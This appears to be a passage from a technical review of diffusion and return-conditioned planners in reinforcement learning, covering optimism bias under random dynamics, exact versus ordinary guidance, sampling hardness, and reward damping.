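A planner that draws a fresh plan at every step still follows this policy, as long as each plan runs to the end of the task. Rewards already collected multiply the weight of every remaining plan by the same constant, so they cancel. The state must also contain everything the prior depends on. For example, if people with different habits supplied the recordings, the robot's history indicates whose habits its trajectory resembles, and replanning from the current state alone discards that information. Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the state may then have to include the full history.

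Most planners look a fixed number of steps ahead, and the horizon moves forward with the robot. They do this because prediction errors compound over long plans, a reason *MODIP* (2026) gives for planning with learned models in general. If rewards beyond the horizon count as zero, each new plan solves a slightly different problem, and the equivalence fails. For example, suppose a robot earns 0.1 for every step it stands still and 10 for reaching a spot five steps away. With a horizon of four steps, none of its plans from the starting point includes the 10. Raising β only makes it stand still more reliably. A lower β could do better, because the robot would sometimes wander a step closer, bringing the 10 within its horizon.

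The usual remedy adds an estimate of future return from the last state in the plan. The equivalence holds exactly if that estimate is the soft value V. An average of recorded returns is generally too low because it estimates the expected return from going back to imitating the data after the plan ends.

### Tilting the environment's luck

If the environment flips a coin at the second fork instead of letting the robot choose, the paths, their returns and their prior probabilities stay the same. A planner that models only states, like the Decision Diffuser, therefore has the same q_β and still goes left 61 percent of the time. But going left no longer has any advantage, because the robot cannot influence the coin and both directions have an average return of 1, so the optimal policy now splits evenly between them.

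Levine shows where the error enters. With random outcomes, the recursion that matches q_β becomes

Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β)·log E[exp(βV_{t+1}(s′))]

where the average runs over the possible next states s′. The exponential gives most of the weight to the best outcome, so one very good possibility can outweigh several likely bad ones. For small β, the formula adds a bonus of about β/2 times the variance of V_{t+1}, which rewards an action for being unpredictable.

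The tilt also changes the environment's dynamics within the plan. Under q_β, the probability of each next state is its true probability multiplied by exp(βV_{t+1}(s′)) and normalized. Levine interprets this as letting the agent control the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. Part of the KL divergence comes from better actions and part from more favorable transitions, but the robot can reproduce only the actions. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, a 2025 review, gives diffusion planners a target distribution with this problem.

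Tilting whole trajectories can be optimal even when the dynamics are random. It is optimal in Kappen's control problems, where the controller can push the system along any path that the noise might have produced, and in Todorov's, where the controller sets the transition probabilities itself. The error arises when a good outcome depends on something that no action can bring about.

Levine's repair is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the policy vary. The objective becomes expected return minus 1/β times the KL divergence of the chosen actions from the recorded ones. The formula for V stays the same, while Q becomes

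Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

This recursion takes a soft maximum over the robot's actions and an ordinary average over the environment's transitions. Levine also shows that, among distributions that keep the dynamics unchanged, the resulting distribution is the closest to the tilted one in KL divergence.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a risky action pays 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The risky action pays 0.4 on average. The recorded behavior chooses each action half the time, for an average return of 0.70.

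Suppose the safe action always returns 1, and the risky action returns 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At β = 2, the trajectory tilt gives the safe action a weight of exp(2), or 7.4, and the risky action a weight of 0.1·exp(8) + 0.9, or 299, so the planner takes the risky action 98 percent of the time. With a KL penalty on actions alone, the weights depend on expected returns. They are exp(2 × 1) and exp(2 × 0.4) respectively, so the policy chooses the safe action 77 percent of the time.

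| β | Risky action, trajectory tilt | Return in the plans | Return obtained | Risky action, action tilt | Return obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 43% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 70% | 2.71 | 0.58 | 35% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 98% | 3.92 | 0.41 | 23% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 100% | 4.00 | 0.40 | 5% | 0.97 |
| limit | 100% | 4 | 0.40 | 0% | 1 |

The return in plans drawn from q_β rises with β, as the variance formula in the previous section implies, but the formula does not cover what happens when a robot carries out those plans. At β = 2, the risky action succeeds in 99.7 percent of the plans that include it but in only 10 percent of actual attempts. The return from carrying out the plans peaks at about 0.71 near β = 0.27, and above β ≈ 0.51 the planner does worse than imitation.

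A planner can make the same error at a guidance scale of zero if it selects among sampled plans. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes this selection procedure. If the planner in this example draws 20 unguided plans and keeps the one with the highest return, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one plan includes a win, in which case the planner takes the risky action.

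Other trajectory models have the same flaw. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability and one that gives 6 or 4. The second is better on average and in the worst case. A planner that searches for the sequence with the highest predicted return chooses the first, because it could give 10. The paper is concerned with autonomous driving, where such a planner could rely on other drivers giving way.

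### Averaging before the exponential

The trajectory tilt averages exp(βJ) over outcomes, so the best outcome dominates. Methods that tilt single actions by an estimated Q-value average the return first and then take the exponential. They therefore use the risky action's average return, 0.4, however large its best payoff is. This avoids the optimism, as long as the Q-value estimate is an average.

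That condition is easy to violate. If advantage-weighted regression takes each advantage from a single recorded return, it averages after the exponential, which brings back the optimism. A Q-value estimated for the recorded behavior has a different limitation. It leaves out the better choices that the new policy will make later, so tilting by it improves on the data but doesn't fully solve Levine's recursion when the task has several steps.

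Banerjee and Schneider (2026), in *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search*, found the optimism in Diffuser itself and tried to correct it by averaging. Their simulated robot searches a grid for a hidden target with a noisy sensor, and its state is its current belief about where the target is. When Diffuser generated beliefs and actions together, it produced plans in which the robot detected the target with its first action. A plan that succeeds immediately doesn't need a thorough search, and the generated actions did not cover the grid well.

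Their version generates only the actions, given the current belief. They train its return predictor on rewards averaged over possible target positions and sensor readings. On an 8-by-8 grid, the new planner needed fewer measurements to find the target than the short-sighted search program that had supplied its training data. The comparison averaged only 10 trials, but the task is a useful test because acting well in it requires preparing for unlucky outcomes.

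Removing states from the plan does not always remove luck. Suppose the recorded gamblers collect a prize only after winning. The action "collect" then reveals that the gamble was won, so the sequence "gamble, then collect" always has a return of 4 in the data, and a predictor trained on action sequences could learn that it reliably returns 4. A fixed sequence of actions also undervalues situations where the robot could wait, observe and adapt, although replanning recovers some of that ability.

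### Repairs for return-conditioned planners

Much of the work on luck concerns a simpler family of methods. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed, and the user then asks it for a high return. Decision Transformer is the best-known example, and the Decision Diffuser's request for a return of 1 works on the same principle. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data, the probability of an action is proportional to

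π₀(a|s)·P(return = g | s, a)

where g is the requested return. If g is the highest possible return, this is the limit of the trajectory tilt as β goes to infinity, because that limit keeps only the trajectories with the highest return. Their results therefore also apply to the far end of the dial.

Requesting a more modest return can help. In the safe and risky example, requesting 1 selects the safe action every time. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case where no requested return reliably selects the good action. The good action yields 1 with probability 1 − ε and the bad one yields 1 with probability ε, but the good action makes up only a fraction ε of the choices in the data. Requesting 1 produces an even split, since the good action's higher chance of success exactly offsets its rarity. Requesting 0, the only other return, makes the bad action more likely than the good one.

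Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a return-conditioned policy reliably achieves what the user requests only if, given the history and the actions so far, the request contains no information about the outcome of the environment's randomness. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into clusters and trains the cluster labels so that they don't help predict the next state. It then replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of its cluster, so lucky and unlucky runs of the same behavior get the same value. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum score is 1, ESPER scored 0.81, against 0.57 for Decision Transformer and 0.70 for a strong method that learns expected returns directly. The clustering depends on a good model of the environment and on adversarial training, which can be sensitive to its settings.

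Different behaviors can have the same average return, so a policy conditioned on that average may mix them. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to ESPER in *Dichotomy of Control*, and add that ESPER does not account for random rewards. They condition instead on a learned code that describes the future, constrained to contain no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action provide. At run time, they sample many codes and use the one with the highest predicted average return. If the constraint holds and the networks fit perfectly, the policy's average return equals the prediction. On a simulated frozen lake where the robot often slips sideways, their method's advantage over Decision Transformer was clearest when the recorded behavior was poor.

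Villaflor and colleagues also train separate models for the robot's choices and the environment's, but they choose the behavior whose worst predicted outcome is best. This suits driving, where a crash matters more than a slow trip. But it replaces optimism with pessimism, so it doesn't maximize expected return either.

Russo found a fix that needs no clusters or codes. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return, and imitates the actions in the successful ones. This multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to its average rescaled return. The weight is linear in return instead of exponential, so luck averages out. In the safe and risky example, dividing returns by 4 gives the actions success rates of 0.25 and 0.10, so the policy chooses the safe action 71 percent of the time. Russo proves that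 exact conditioning of this kind never lowers the expected return, but the improvement can be tiny. With two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, it closes only 1 percent of the gap in expected return between an even split and the best policy.

Labeling only high returns as successes strengthens the selection, but setting the threshold too high can make the policy worse. Russo simulated 99 volatile actions with an average return of 0.5 and one dependable action with an average of 0.9. Moderately high thresholds favored the dependable action, but very high ones favored volatile actions that occasionally returned more, which made the policy worse than imitation.

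Some recent work improves return-conditioned methods without solving the luck problem. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) requests the highest return that the data contain from each state, which lets a policy combine the best parts of different trajectories. In a random environment, the highest recorded return may just be the luckiest. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the requested return would be 4, so the policy would choose the risky action.

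*DPDP* (2026) uses value to guide a diffusion planner's choice of actions. The planner proposes a next state, and a second network picks an action to reach it. That network normally picks actions that are common in the recordings, but DPDP shifts it toward actions that a value-trained policy is more likely to choose. This improved the planner's results on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks. DPDP can correct a poor choice among actions that might reach the proposed state, but it can't avoid a risky action if only risky actions can reach that state.

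### Which maximum lies at the far end?

In a deterministic environment, raising β without limit selects the plan with the highest return that the prior allows. When outcomes are random, the result depends on what the method tilts. Tilting actions by their average outcomes selects the actions with the highest expected return, while tilting whole trajectories selects the trajectory with the highest possible return, however unlikely it is.

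In a nearly deterministic environment, the tilted distribution still differs from the optimal policy, but only at a higher β. If a lucky outcome has a small probability ε and beats the safe alternative by Δ, it begins to dominate once β exceeds roughly log(1/ε)/Δ. Reducing the risky action's chance of winning from one in ten to one in a million raises the switching point from β ≈ 0.51 to only about 4.6. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find a similar limit for return-conditioned policies. Their bound on how far the obtained return falls below the requested return is proportional to ε(1/α + 2), where ε here is the chance of a random deviation at each step and α is the probability of the requested return in the data, so a small ε helps little if α is just as small.

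This problem seldom shows up on standard benchmarks. Paster and colleagues note that the usual locomotion tasks and Atari games are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so good scores on them do not show whether a planner approaches the best-case return or the highest expected return. A planner that generates states and actions together, and samples exactly from q_β, approaches the best-case return as β increases. The two returns are the same when actions have deterministic outcomes, but in a random environment a higher β can make the planner both more confident and less successful.

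## What guidance would sample the tilted distribution exactly?

The previous two sections assumed that a planner can sample plans from q_β. A diffusion model samples by following a score at every noise level, so to sample q_β it needs the score of noisy plans from q_β. Nobody has plans from q_β to train on. Lu and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper on energy-guided sampling that this score is the prior's score plus one extra term, which is similar but not identical to the one Diffuser uses.

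### Tilt first, then add noise

As before, a noisy plan is x = a·x₀ + σ·z. Let p_σ(x) be the density of noisy plans when the clean ones come from the prior, and q_β,σ(x) the density when they come from q_β. The noise works the same way in both cases, so

q_β,σ(x) = ∫ N(x; a·x₀, σ²) · p(x₀) · exp(βJ(x₀)) / Z_β dx₀

where N(x; a·x₀, σ²) is the probability density of reaching x from x₀. By Bayes' rule, N(x; a·x₀, σ²)·p(x₀) equals p_σ(x)·p(x₀ | x). The factor p_σ(x) doesn't depend on x₀ and comes out of the integral, which leaves an average over the clean plans that could lie behind x:

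q_β,σ(x) = p_σ(x) · E[exp(βJ(x₀)) | x] / Z_β

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x removes the constant Z_β:

∇ log q_β,σ(x) = ∇ log p_σ(x) + ∇ log E[exp(βJ(x₀)) | x]

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and the second is exact guidance. The expectation in the second term is over clean plans from the prior, so a program can estimate it from recordings and their returns, without samples from q_β. At zero noise, only one clean plan is possible, so exact guidance is β∇J. At full noise, x is independent of x₀, so the expectation equals Z_β everywhere and the guidance is zero. A guided sampler can therefore start from the same pure noise as an unguided one.

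Exact guidance requires tilting the finished plans before adding noise, whereas multiplying p_σ(x) by exp(βJ(x)) tilts them afterwards. Suppose that a plan is a single number with a standard normal prior, J = x₀, β = 1, and a² + σ² = 1. Tilting first moves the mean to 1, and adding noise then shrinks it to a, which is 0 at full noise. If the noise is added first, the noisy plans have mean 0 and variance 1, so tilting moves their mean to 1 at every noise level, even when nothing of the plan is left. J gives the return of a finished plan, but a noisy plan could correspond to many finished plans. In a maze, J may not have a sensible value for a noisy plan halfway between two corridors.

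### What ordinary guidance leaves out

For small β, the logarithm of the expectation expands into

log E[exp(βJ) | x] = β·E[J | x] + (β²/2)·Var(J | x) + (β³/6)·κ₃(J | x) + …

where κ₃ measures how skewed the returns are, and all the averages run over clean plans consistent with x. Diffuser trains its return predictor with a squared-error penalty, so the best it can learn is E[J | x]. Multiplying the gradient by s gives s·∇E[J | x], which is the first term of the expansion with β = s. All the later terms are missing.

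The missing terms are small if β is small compared with one over the spread of returns given x. They are also small if little noise remains, because x then nearly determines the return. If they are the same for every x, they have no effect, because guidance uses only their gradients. This happens with a Gaussian prior and a linear return, where s = β is exact for any β.

In *VaLoP*, a paper on guiding image generators and robot policies, Kim (2026) also treats the mean return as the leading term when rewards are small. Kim notes that existing methods, including those that guide robots with a learned critic, estimate the gradient of this mean. Diffuser's approximation is therefore still in use.

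The two corridors from the first section (left with prior probability 0.9 and return 1, right with 0.1 and 3) show how large the error can be. Let R be the probability, given the noisy plan, that the clean plan goes right. Then

log E[exp(βJ) | x] = β + log(1 + R·(exp(2β) − 1))

while β times the mean return is β(1 + 2R). Both rise by 2β as R goes from 0 to 1, but the mean return rises at a constant rate, while the exact expression rises steeply at first and then levels off. The table gives the scale s at which ordinary guidance would have the same strength as exact guidance.

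| β | R = 0.01 | R = 0.1 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 17 | 4.2 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 50 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.56 |

At β = 0.1 the correct scale is close to β throughout. At β = 2 it falls from 4.2 to 0.54 as the plan settles into the right corridor, so no single value of s can reproduce exact guidance. Guidance with s = 2 is too weak while the plan is probably going left, and too strong once it is probably going right.

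Exact guidance also stops growing at high β, whereas ordinary guidance keeps growing in proportion to s. The expression above approaches 3β + log R, whose gradient does not depend on β. By then the right corridor has nearly all the probability, so raising β further barely changes the distribution.

### Three estimators

Lu and colleagues compare three ways to train or compute the guidance. One is mean-return regression, used in Diffuser, which learns E[J | x]. Another is diffusion posterior sampling, which needs no return predictor for noisy plans. The denoiser predicts the average clean plan, E[x₀ | x], and the method uses that plan's return, J(E[x₀ | x]). The average of a left route and a right route may run through the wall between them, so its return can be far from that of either route. The two methods agree when the return is linear.

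Their own method, contrastive energy prediction, estimates the log-expectation itself. The training program

1. takes K clean samples and adds the same amount of noise to each,
2. gives each sample a label proportional to exp(βJ), scaled so that the K labels sum to 1,
3. has a network f assign a number to each noisy sample, and turns these numbers into K probabilities proportional to exp(f),
4. adjusts the network to bring the probabilities closer to the labels, using the cross-entropy penalty common in classification.

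Many clean samples could have produced a given noisy one, so the network can only match the average label. Without label scaling, that average is E[exp(βJ) | x], and the best f is its logarithm plus a constant that disappears in the gradient. Scaling the labels introduces a bias that shrinks as K grows, but Lu and colleagues needed the scaling for stable training. Regressing exp(f) on exp(βJ) also has the right solution in theory, but a few very large targets dominate the loss.

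They tested the methods on two-dimensional distributions, holding s at 1 and raising β. The contrastive method gave the most accurate samples, and its advantage was clearest at large β, as the expansion predicts. Diffusion posterior sampling gave the least accurate samples.

On the nine locomotion datasets in D4RL, the contrastive method averaged 86.6, against 75.3 for Diffuser. This comparison does not isolate the guidance. Lu and colleagues guide single actions with a learned estimate of future return and use 15 denoising steps, while Diffuser generates whole trajectories and used 100 steps in their comparison. A better test changes only how the guidance network learns:

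| Method within Lu and colleagues' system | Locomotion | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on exp(βJ) | 58.1 | 24.5 |
| Mean-return regression | 68.0 | 46.4 |
| Best of 50 unguided actions | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| Contrastive energy prediction | 86.6 | 78.3 |

Here the contrastive method leads mean-return regression by 18.6 points in locomotion, a larger lead than it has over Diffuser. Some of this gap may come from tuning, since Lu and colleagues kept their other settings fixed when they swapped the training objective. The low score for regression on exp(βJ) also shows that an objective with the right solution can still perform poorly if a network can't learn that solution reliably.

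Even the winning system did not sample a tilted distribution exactly. Lu and colleagues trained the guidance at β = 3, then multiplied it by a scale s between 1 and 10, tuned for each task. Only s = 1 is exact, and they used it on one of fifteen tasks. Multiplying exact guidance by s gives s·∇ log E[exp(βJ) | x], whereas a tilt with inverse temperature sβ requires ∇ log E[exp(sβJ) | x]. The two agree only at zero noise. Lu and colleagues report that raising β alone worked in two dimensions but not on harder tasks, and suggest that their networks were too small to learn the guidance at high β. The scores are good evidence that the guidance signal is better, but weaker evidence that exact samples from q_β make good actions.

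Kim traces the errors of the cheaper estimators to high noise, when a sample still has to settle on a mode. The gradient of the mean return has a simple form:

∇E[J | x] = (a/σ²)·Cov(x₀, J | x)

The covariance is between the clean plan and its return, so the gradient points toward plans with above-average returns. Diffusion posterior sampling replaces J with a linear approximation, which is poor when the possible clean plans are far apart. A return predictor trained on noisy recordings has a different problem if the generator's samples differ from those recordings, a mismatch that also matters most at high noise. On a large image generator, a single guidance step with either method raised a measure of image quality less than half as much at high noise as at low noise.

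Kim's remedy computes the gradient one denoising step ahead, at a cleaner point, and carries it back to the current step. A faster version had the highest success rates of the methods compared on two robot manipulation benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa. However, the remedy improves only the estimate of the first term in the expansion and doesn't add the missing terms.

### Denoising as a control problem

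Exact guidance also solves a control problem like Kappen's, except that the system under control is the denoising process instead of the robot. The state is the partly denoised plan, and its passive dynamics are the unguided denoising steps. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, use this formulation to fine-tune image generators. The controller receives a reward when denoising ends, here βJ, and pays half the squared size of its push at every moment. The total payment, on average, is the KL divergence between the guided and unguided denoising paths from the same starting noise. The best push is proportional to ∇ log h(x), where

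h(x) = E[exp(βJ(x₀)) | x]

and the average runs over the ways that unguided denoising could continue from x.

Probability theorists call this change to a random process a Doob h-transform. If unguided denoising moves from x to x′ with probability p(x′ | x), the guided process moves there with probability

p(x′ | x) · h(x′)/h(x)

These probabilities sum to 1, because h(x) is the average of h(x′) over the possible next steps. Multiplying them along a whole denoising run cancels every intermediate h, so the run's probability changes by a factor of exp(βJ(x₀))/h(x_start), where x_start is the starting noise.

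The result is q_β only if h(x_start) is the same for every starting noise. Otherwise each starting point gets its own normalizer, and the controller cannot shift probability from unpromising starts to promising ones. In the corridor example at β = 2, q_β goes right 86 percent of the time. Suppose half the starting noises always lead left, and the other half lead right 20 percent of the time without guidance. The controller can raise that 20 percent to 93 percent, but the first half still go left, so the planner goes right 47 percent of the time. If the starting noise determined the corridor, the controller could not change it, and the planner would still go right 10 percent of the time.

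Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this bias with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds enough fresh noise during denoising to make the finished sample independent of its starting point. Denoising can add noise at any rate g² without changing the distribution of unguided samples, as long as it moves along the score with strength g²/2 + η, where η depends on how training adds noise. Replacing the prior's score with the tilted distribution's score therefore adds (g²/2 + η)·∇ log h, while the optimal controller adds g²·∇ log h. These terms are equal when g² = 2η, and *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) also gives this condition as sufficient for reaching the tilted distribution. The standard noisy sampler satisfies it, so Diffuser's factor Σ, the variance of the fresh noise, is the right multiplier for a gradient of log h.

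A sampler that adds no fresh noise can still sample q_β. Lu and colleagues use one, and it doesn't depend on the control problem's penalty because they replace the score at every noise level. The noise schedule matters when a designer fine-tunes a diffusion model with a KL penalty on its denoising paths. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that language models fine-tuned with such a penalty do not have this bias, because they do not start from a noise variable.

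Exact guidance does not remove the optimism described in the previous section, which comes from the environment's randomness and not the sampler's.

### Returns that allow a shortcut

If the log-expectation had a simple formula, nobody would need to train a network to estimate it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get one from two approximations. They replace the estimated future return Q with a straight line in the action, and treat the clean actions consistent with a noisy one as Gaussian. Averaging the exponential of a linear function over a Gaussian gives

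log E[exp(βQ) | x] ≈ β·(linear estimate of Q at the mean) + (β²/2)·GᵀCG

where G is the slope of Q and C is the covariance of the Gaussian. The last term is the variance term that ordinary guidance omits. A network then learns to predict the whole expression. In their default version, C is the same for all noisy actions at a given noise level, so the variance term can steer an action only where the slope of Q changes. Hu and colleagues report better results than most earlier methods on more than 30 offline tasks. The formula is only nearly exact, though, and a Gaussian is a poor description of a noisy plan that might still end up in either of two corridors.

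For a linear return, there is an exact shortcut that works with any prior. If J(x₀) = c·x₀, then

E_β[x₀ | x] = E_p[x₀ | x + (σ²β/a)·c]

The left-hand side is the average clean plan that a denoiser for q_β would predict, and the right-hand side is the original denoiser's prediction at a shifted input. The two are equal because multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only shifts it, which is also the reason behind Diffuser's guided step. The sampler therefore needs neither a return predictor nor a gradient. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, derive this result in terms of scores and remark that earlier work seems to have missed it.

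The corridor example is linear if −1 stands for left and 1 for right, since J = 2 + x₀. The shift then multiplies the odds of going right by exp(2β) at every noise level, as the tilted distribution requires. In a locomotion task, a return that is just the sum of the forward speeds in the plan is also linear.

McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, extend the idea to nonlinear returns. They consider data whose coordinates are each −1 or 1, and add a coordinate for a binary reward. A tilt toward reward is then linear in the extended data, however complicated the reward is. The diffusion model learns to denoise the data and the reward together, and the sampler shifts only the reward coordinate.

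The shifted inputs differ from the noisy data used in training. A perfect denoiser would handle them correctly, but a network may not. McDonald and Bartlett therefore rescale the coordinates at random during training, often enlarging the reward coordinate, so that the network sees inputs like the shifted ones. They tested the method only on small problems: a 12-coordinate model of magnetic spins, Sudoku puzzles up to 9 by 9, and handwritten digits. Nobody has yet shown that it works for planning, where a success marker could serve as the extra coordinate. Using it there would also move the difficulty into training, since the denoiser would have to learn how noisy plans relate to success at every noise level.

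### When exact sampling is hard

A formula for exact guidance does not guarantee a fast way to compute it. Moitra and colleagues find that, even when the prior's exact scores are known at every noise level, the existence of an efficient sampler depends on whether the return curves upward or downward, and in how many directions.

Suppose a robot makes d moves of fixed whole-number lengths, each forward or backward, and its return is minus the square of its final distance from the start. The recorded robots chose each direction by a coin flip, so the prior and its scores are easy to compute. At β = d + 5, if any plans end exactly at the start, they together have at least 200/201 of the probability under q_β. Sampling from q_β would therefore show whether the lengths can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard: a fast algorithm for it would give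 fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, even one that makes random choices.

The problem is already hard for this return, even though it curves downward only in the direction of the final position. The proof relies on move lengths that can be exponentially large. With short moves, a program could tabulate the positions the robot can reach. Moitra and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm's running time could grow only moderately with the size of the return, but they doubt it.

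An upward-curving quadratic return is easier if it depends on few directions. The exponential of a squared quantity is an average of exponentials of linear functions:

exp(u²/2) = E[exp(uz)], with z drawn from a standard normal distribution

The tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of linear tilts. The sampler picks z with the right probability and then uses the shortcut for linear returns. No such mixture can produce exp(−u²/2), because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex and −u²/2 is not. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of directions, and if that number is unlimited, sampling is hard for convex quadratics too.

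In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) extend the method to any convex return (one that never curves downward) that depends on only k directions and has slope at most L. They build a mixture of linear tilts that weights every point at least as heavily as the target does, draw samples from it, and reject some to correct the difference. If the data lie within a radius D in those k directions, the mixture needs at most (1 + 4βLD)^k parts. With k = 3, a tenfold increase in β can raise this limit almost a thousandfold.

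They also consider replacing the KL divergence penalty with the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far plans have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Under this penalty, the best sampler draws a plan x from the prior and moves it to the plan y that maximizes J(y) minus a multiple of the squared distance from x to y. When the return is concave, meaning that it curves downward, finding y is a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

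| Return | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tractable | Tractable |
| Convex, in a few directions | Tractable | Tractable |
| Concave | Can be hard, even in one direction | Tractable |
| Convex quadratic, in many directions | Can be hard | Can be hard |

The easier problem, which uses a Wasserstein penalty, has a different solution. In one example from Moitra and colleagues, the prior has two equal modes centered at −2 and 2, and the return is −0.15(x − 2)². The KL tilt reduces the left mode's share from 50 percent to about 11 percent. The Wasserstein solution keeps half the samples in each mode but moves the left mode's center to 0, between the original two. If the modes were corridors, plans near 0 could run into the wall between them. A designer who switches penalties to avoid the hardness result therefore gives up both the inverse temperature and the guarantee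 that plans stay within the prior's support.

The hardness results concern the worst case, so sampling may still be feasible for a particular robot's recordings and return. The positive results assume exact scores. A trained network's score errors are small on average over noisy recordings, but a tilted sampler may spend much of its time where recordings are rare. Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of these errors open, and it matters more as β rises and the samples move further from the data.

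## What does a planner sample when its ordinary guidance is scaled up?

The previous section compared ordinary and exact guidance at a single noisy plan. The robot's behavior depends on the distribution of finished plans, which reflects the combined errors of all the denoising steps. For a few simple priors, that distribution has a formula.

### A single Gaussian mode

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, solve the case of a Gaussian prior and a quadratic return. Suppose a plan is a single number x₀ with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the return is J = −(x₀ − g)², which is highest at the target g. The exact tilt moves the mean a fraction 2β/(1 + 2β) of the way to the target and reduces the variance to 1/(1 + 2β). At β = 1, the mean moves 0.67 of the way and the variance is 0.33.

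At each step, their sampler estimates the guidance from a single clean plan x₀, drawn from those that could have produced the noisy plan x. It follows s times the gradient of that plan's return with respect to x. With fine steps, the randomness in these draws averages out, so only the expected gradient matters. If the return is smooth, the expected gradient equals the gradient of the expected return, so the guidance is s·∇E[J | x]. This is mean-return guidance, the kind that Diffuser's return predictor learns. In this example, E[J | x] equals −(E[x₀ | x] − g)² minus a variance that does not depend on x, and its gradient is the guidance term that Dandapanthula and Boffi derive.

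Their sampler is deterministic, meaning that it adds no fresh noise as it denoises. The finished plans are Gaussian, with

fraction moved = √(πs)·exp(−s)·erfi(√s)

variance = exp(−2s)

where erfi(y) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(t²) from 0 to y. At s = 1, the mean moves 1.08 of the way, overshooting the target, and the variance is 0.135. No inverse temperature gives this pair. Under the exact tilt, the fraction moved and the variance always add up to 1, whereas here they add up to 1.21.

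Diffuser's sampler is stochastic, so these formulas do not describe it directly. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) also writes classifier-free guidance for planners as a random draw at each step. The stochastic case has a solution too. Suppose that a² + σ² = 1, and let c = a², which rises from 0 to 1 during denoising. With fine steps and the standard amount of fresh noise, the mean m and variance V of the guided plans, for mean-return guidance, follow

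dm/dc = −m/(2c) − 2sm + 2sg/√c

dV/dc = (1 − V)/c − 4sV

At c = 1, the mean has moved a fraction 1 − exp(−2s) of the way and the variance is (1 − exp(−4s))/(4s). For s = 1, the fraction is 0.86 and the variance is 0.25. The exact tilt would give this mean at β = 3.2 but this variance at β = 1.5.

| s or β | Exact tilt: fraction moved, variance | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
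| 0.1 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.19, 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.63, 0.43 | 0.72, 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.86, 0.25 | 1.08, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.12 | 1.28, 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.91, 0.09 | 1.00, 0.05 | 1.16, 0.00 |

All three nearly agree at 0.1, where the missing terms are small. At larger scales, ordinary guidance optimizes harder than the exact tilt with β = s. If the target is at g = 3, the exact tilt at β = 1 has an expected return of −1.33, while the deterministic sampler at s = 1 reaches −0.19. The sampler gets this higher return by moving its plans further from the prior, 5.8 nats instead of 2.2, but a tilted distribution 5.8 nats from the prior would reach −0.02.

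The deterministic sampler also breaks the rule that expected return never falls as β rises. With g = 3, its expected return peaks at about −0.17 near s = 0.9, drops to −0.74 near s = 2.2 as the plans overshoot, and then rises again. The return predictor is perfect in this example, so the drop comes entirely from the guidance. The stochastic sampler does not overshoot here, and its expected return keeps rising with s.

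### Damping the scale

In this example, exact guidance equals mean-return guidance divided by 1 + 2βv, where v is the variance of the clean plan given the noisy one. Exact guidance is weaker because it includes a variance term that ordinary guidance omits. The further a noisy plan is from the target, the more uncertain its return, and for a given mean return, more uncertainty raises the average of exp(βJ). This partly offsets the fall in mean return away from the target.

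Dandapanthula and Boffi propose to replace the constant scale with

s = β/(1 + 2βv)

which they call reward damping. At β = 1 the scale starts at 1/3 and rises to 1 as the noise disappears. If the prior is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, damping recovers the tilted distribution exactly. A smaller constant scale does not. Setting s = 0.55 in the deterministic sampler gives the right variance for β = 1, but the mean moves 0.77 of the way instead of 0.67.

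The other remedy is to average exp(βJ) over k sampled plans before taking the logarithm. This approaches exact guidance as k grows, but very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distance between the finished plans and those at k = 1 grows no faster than √log k.

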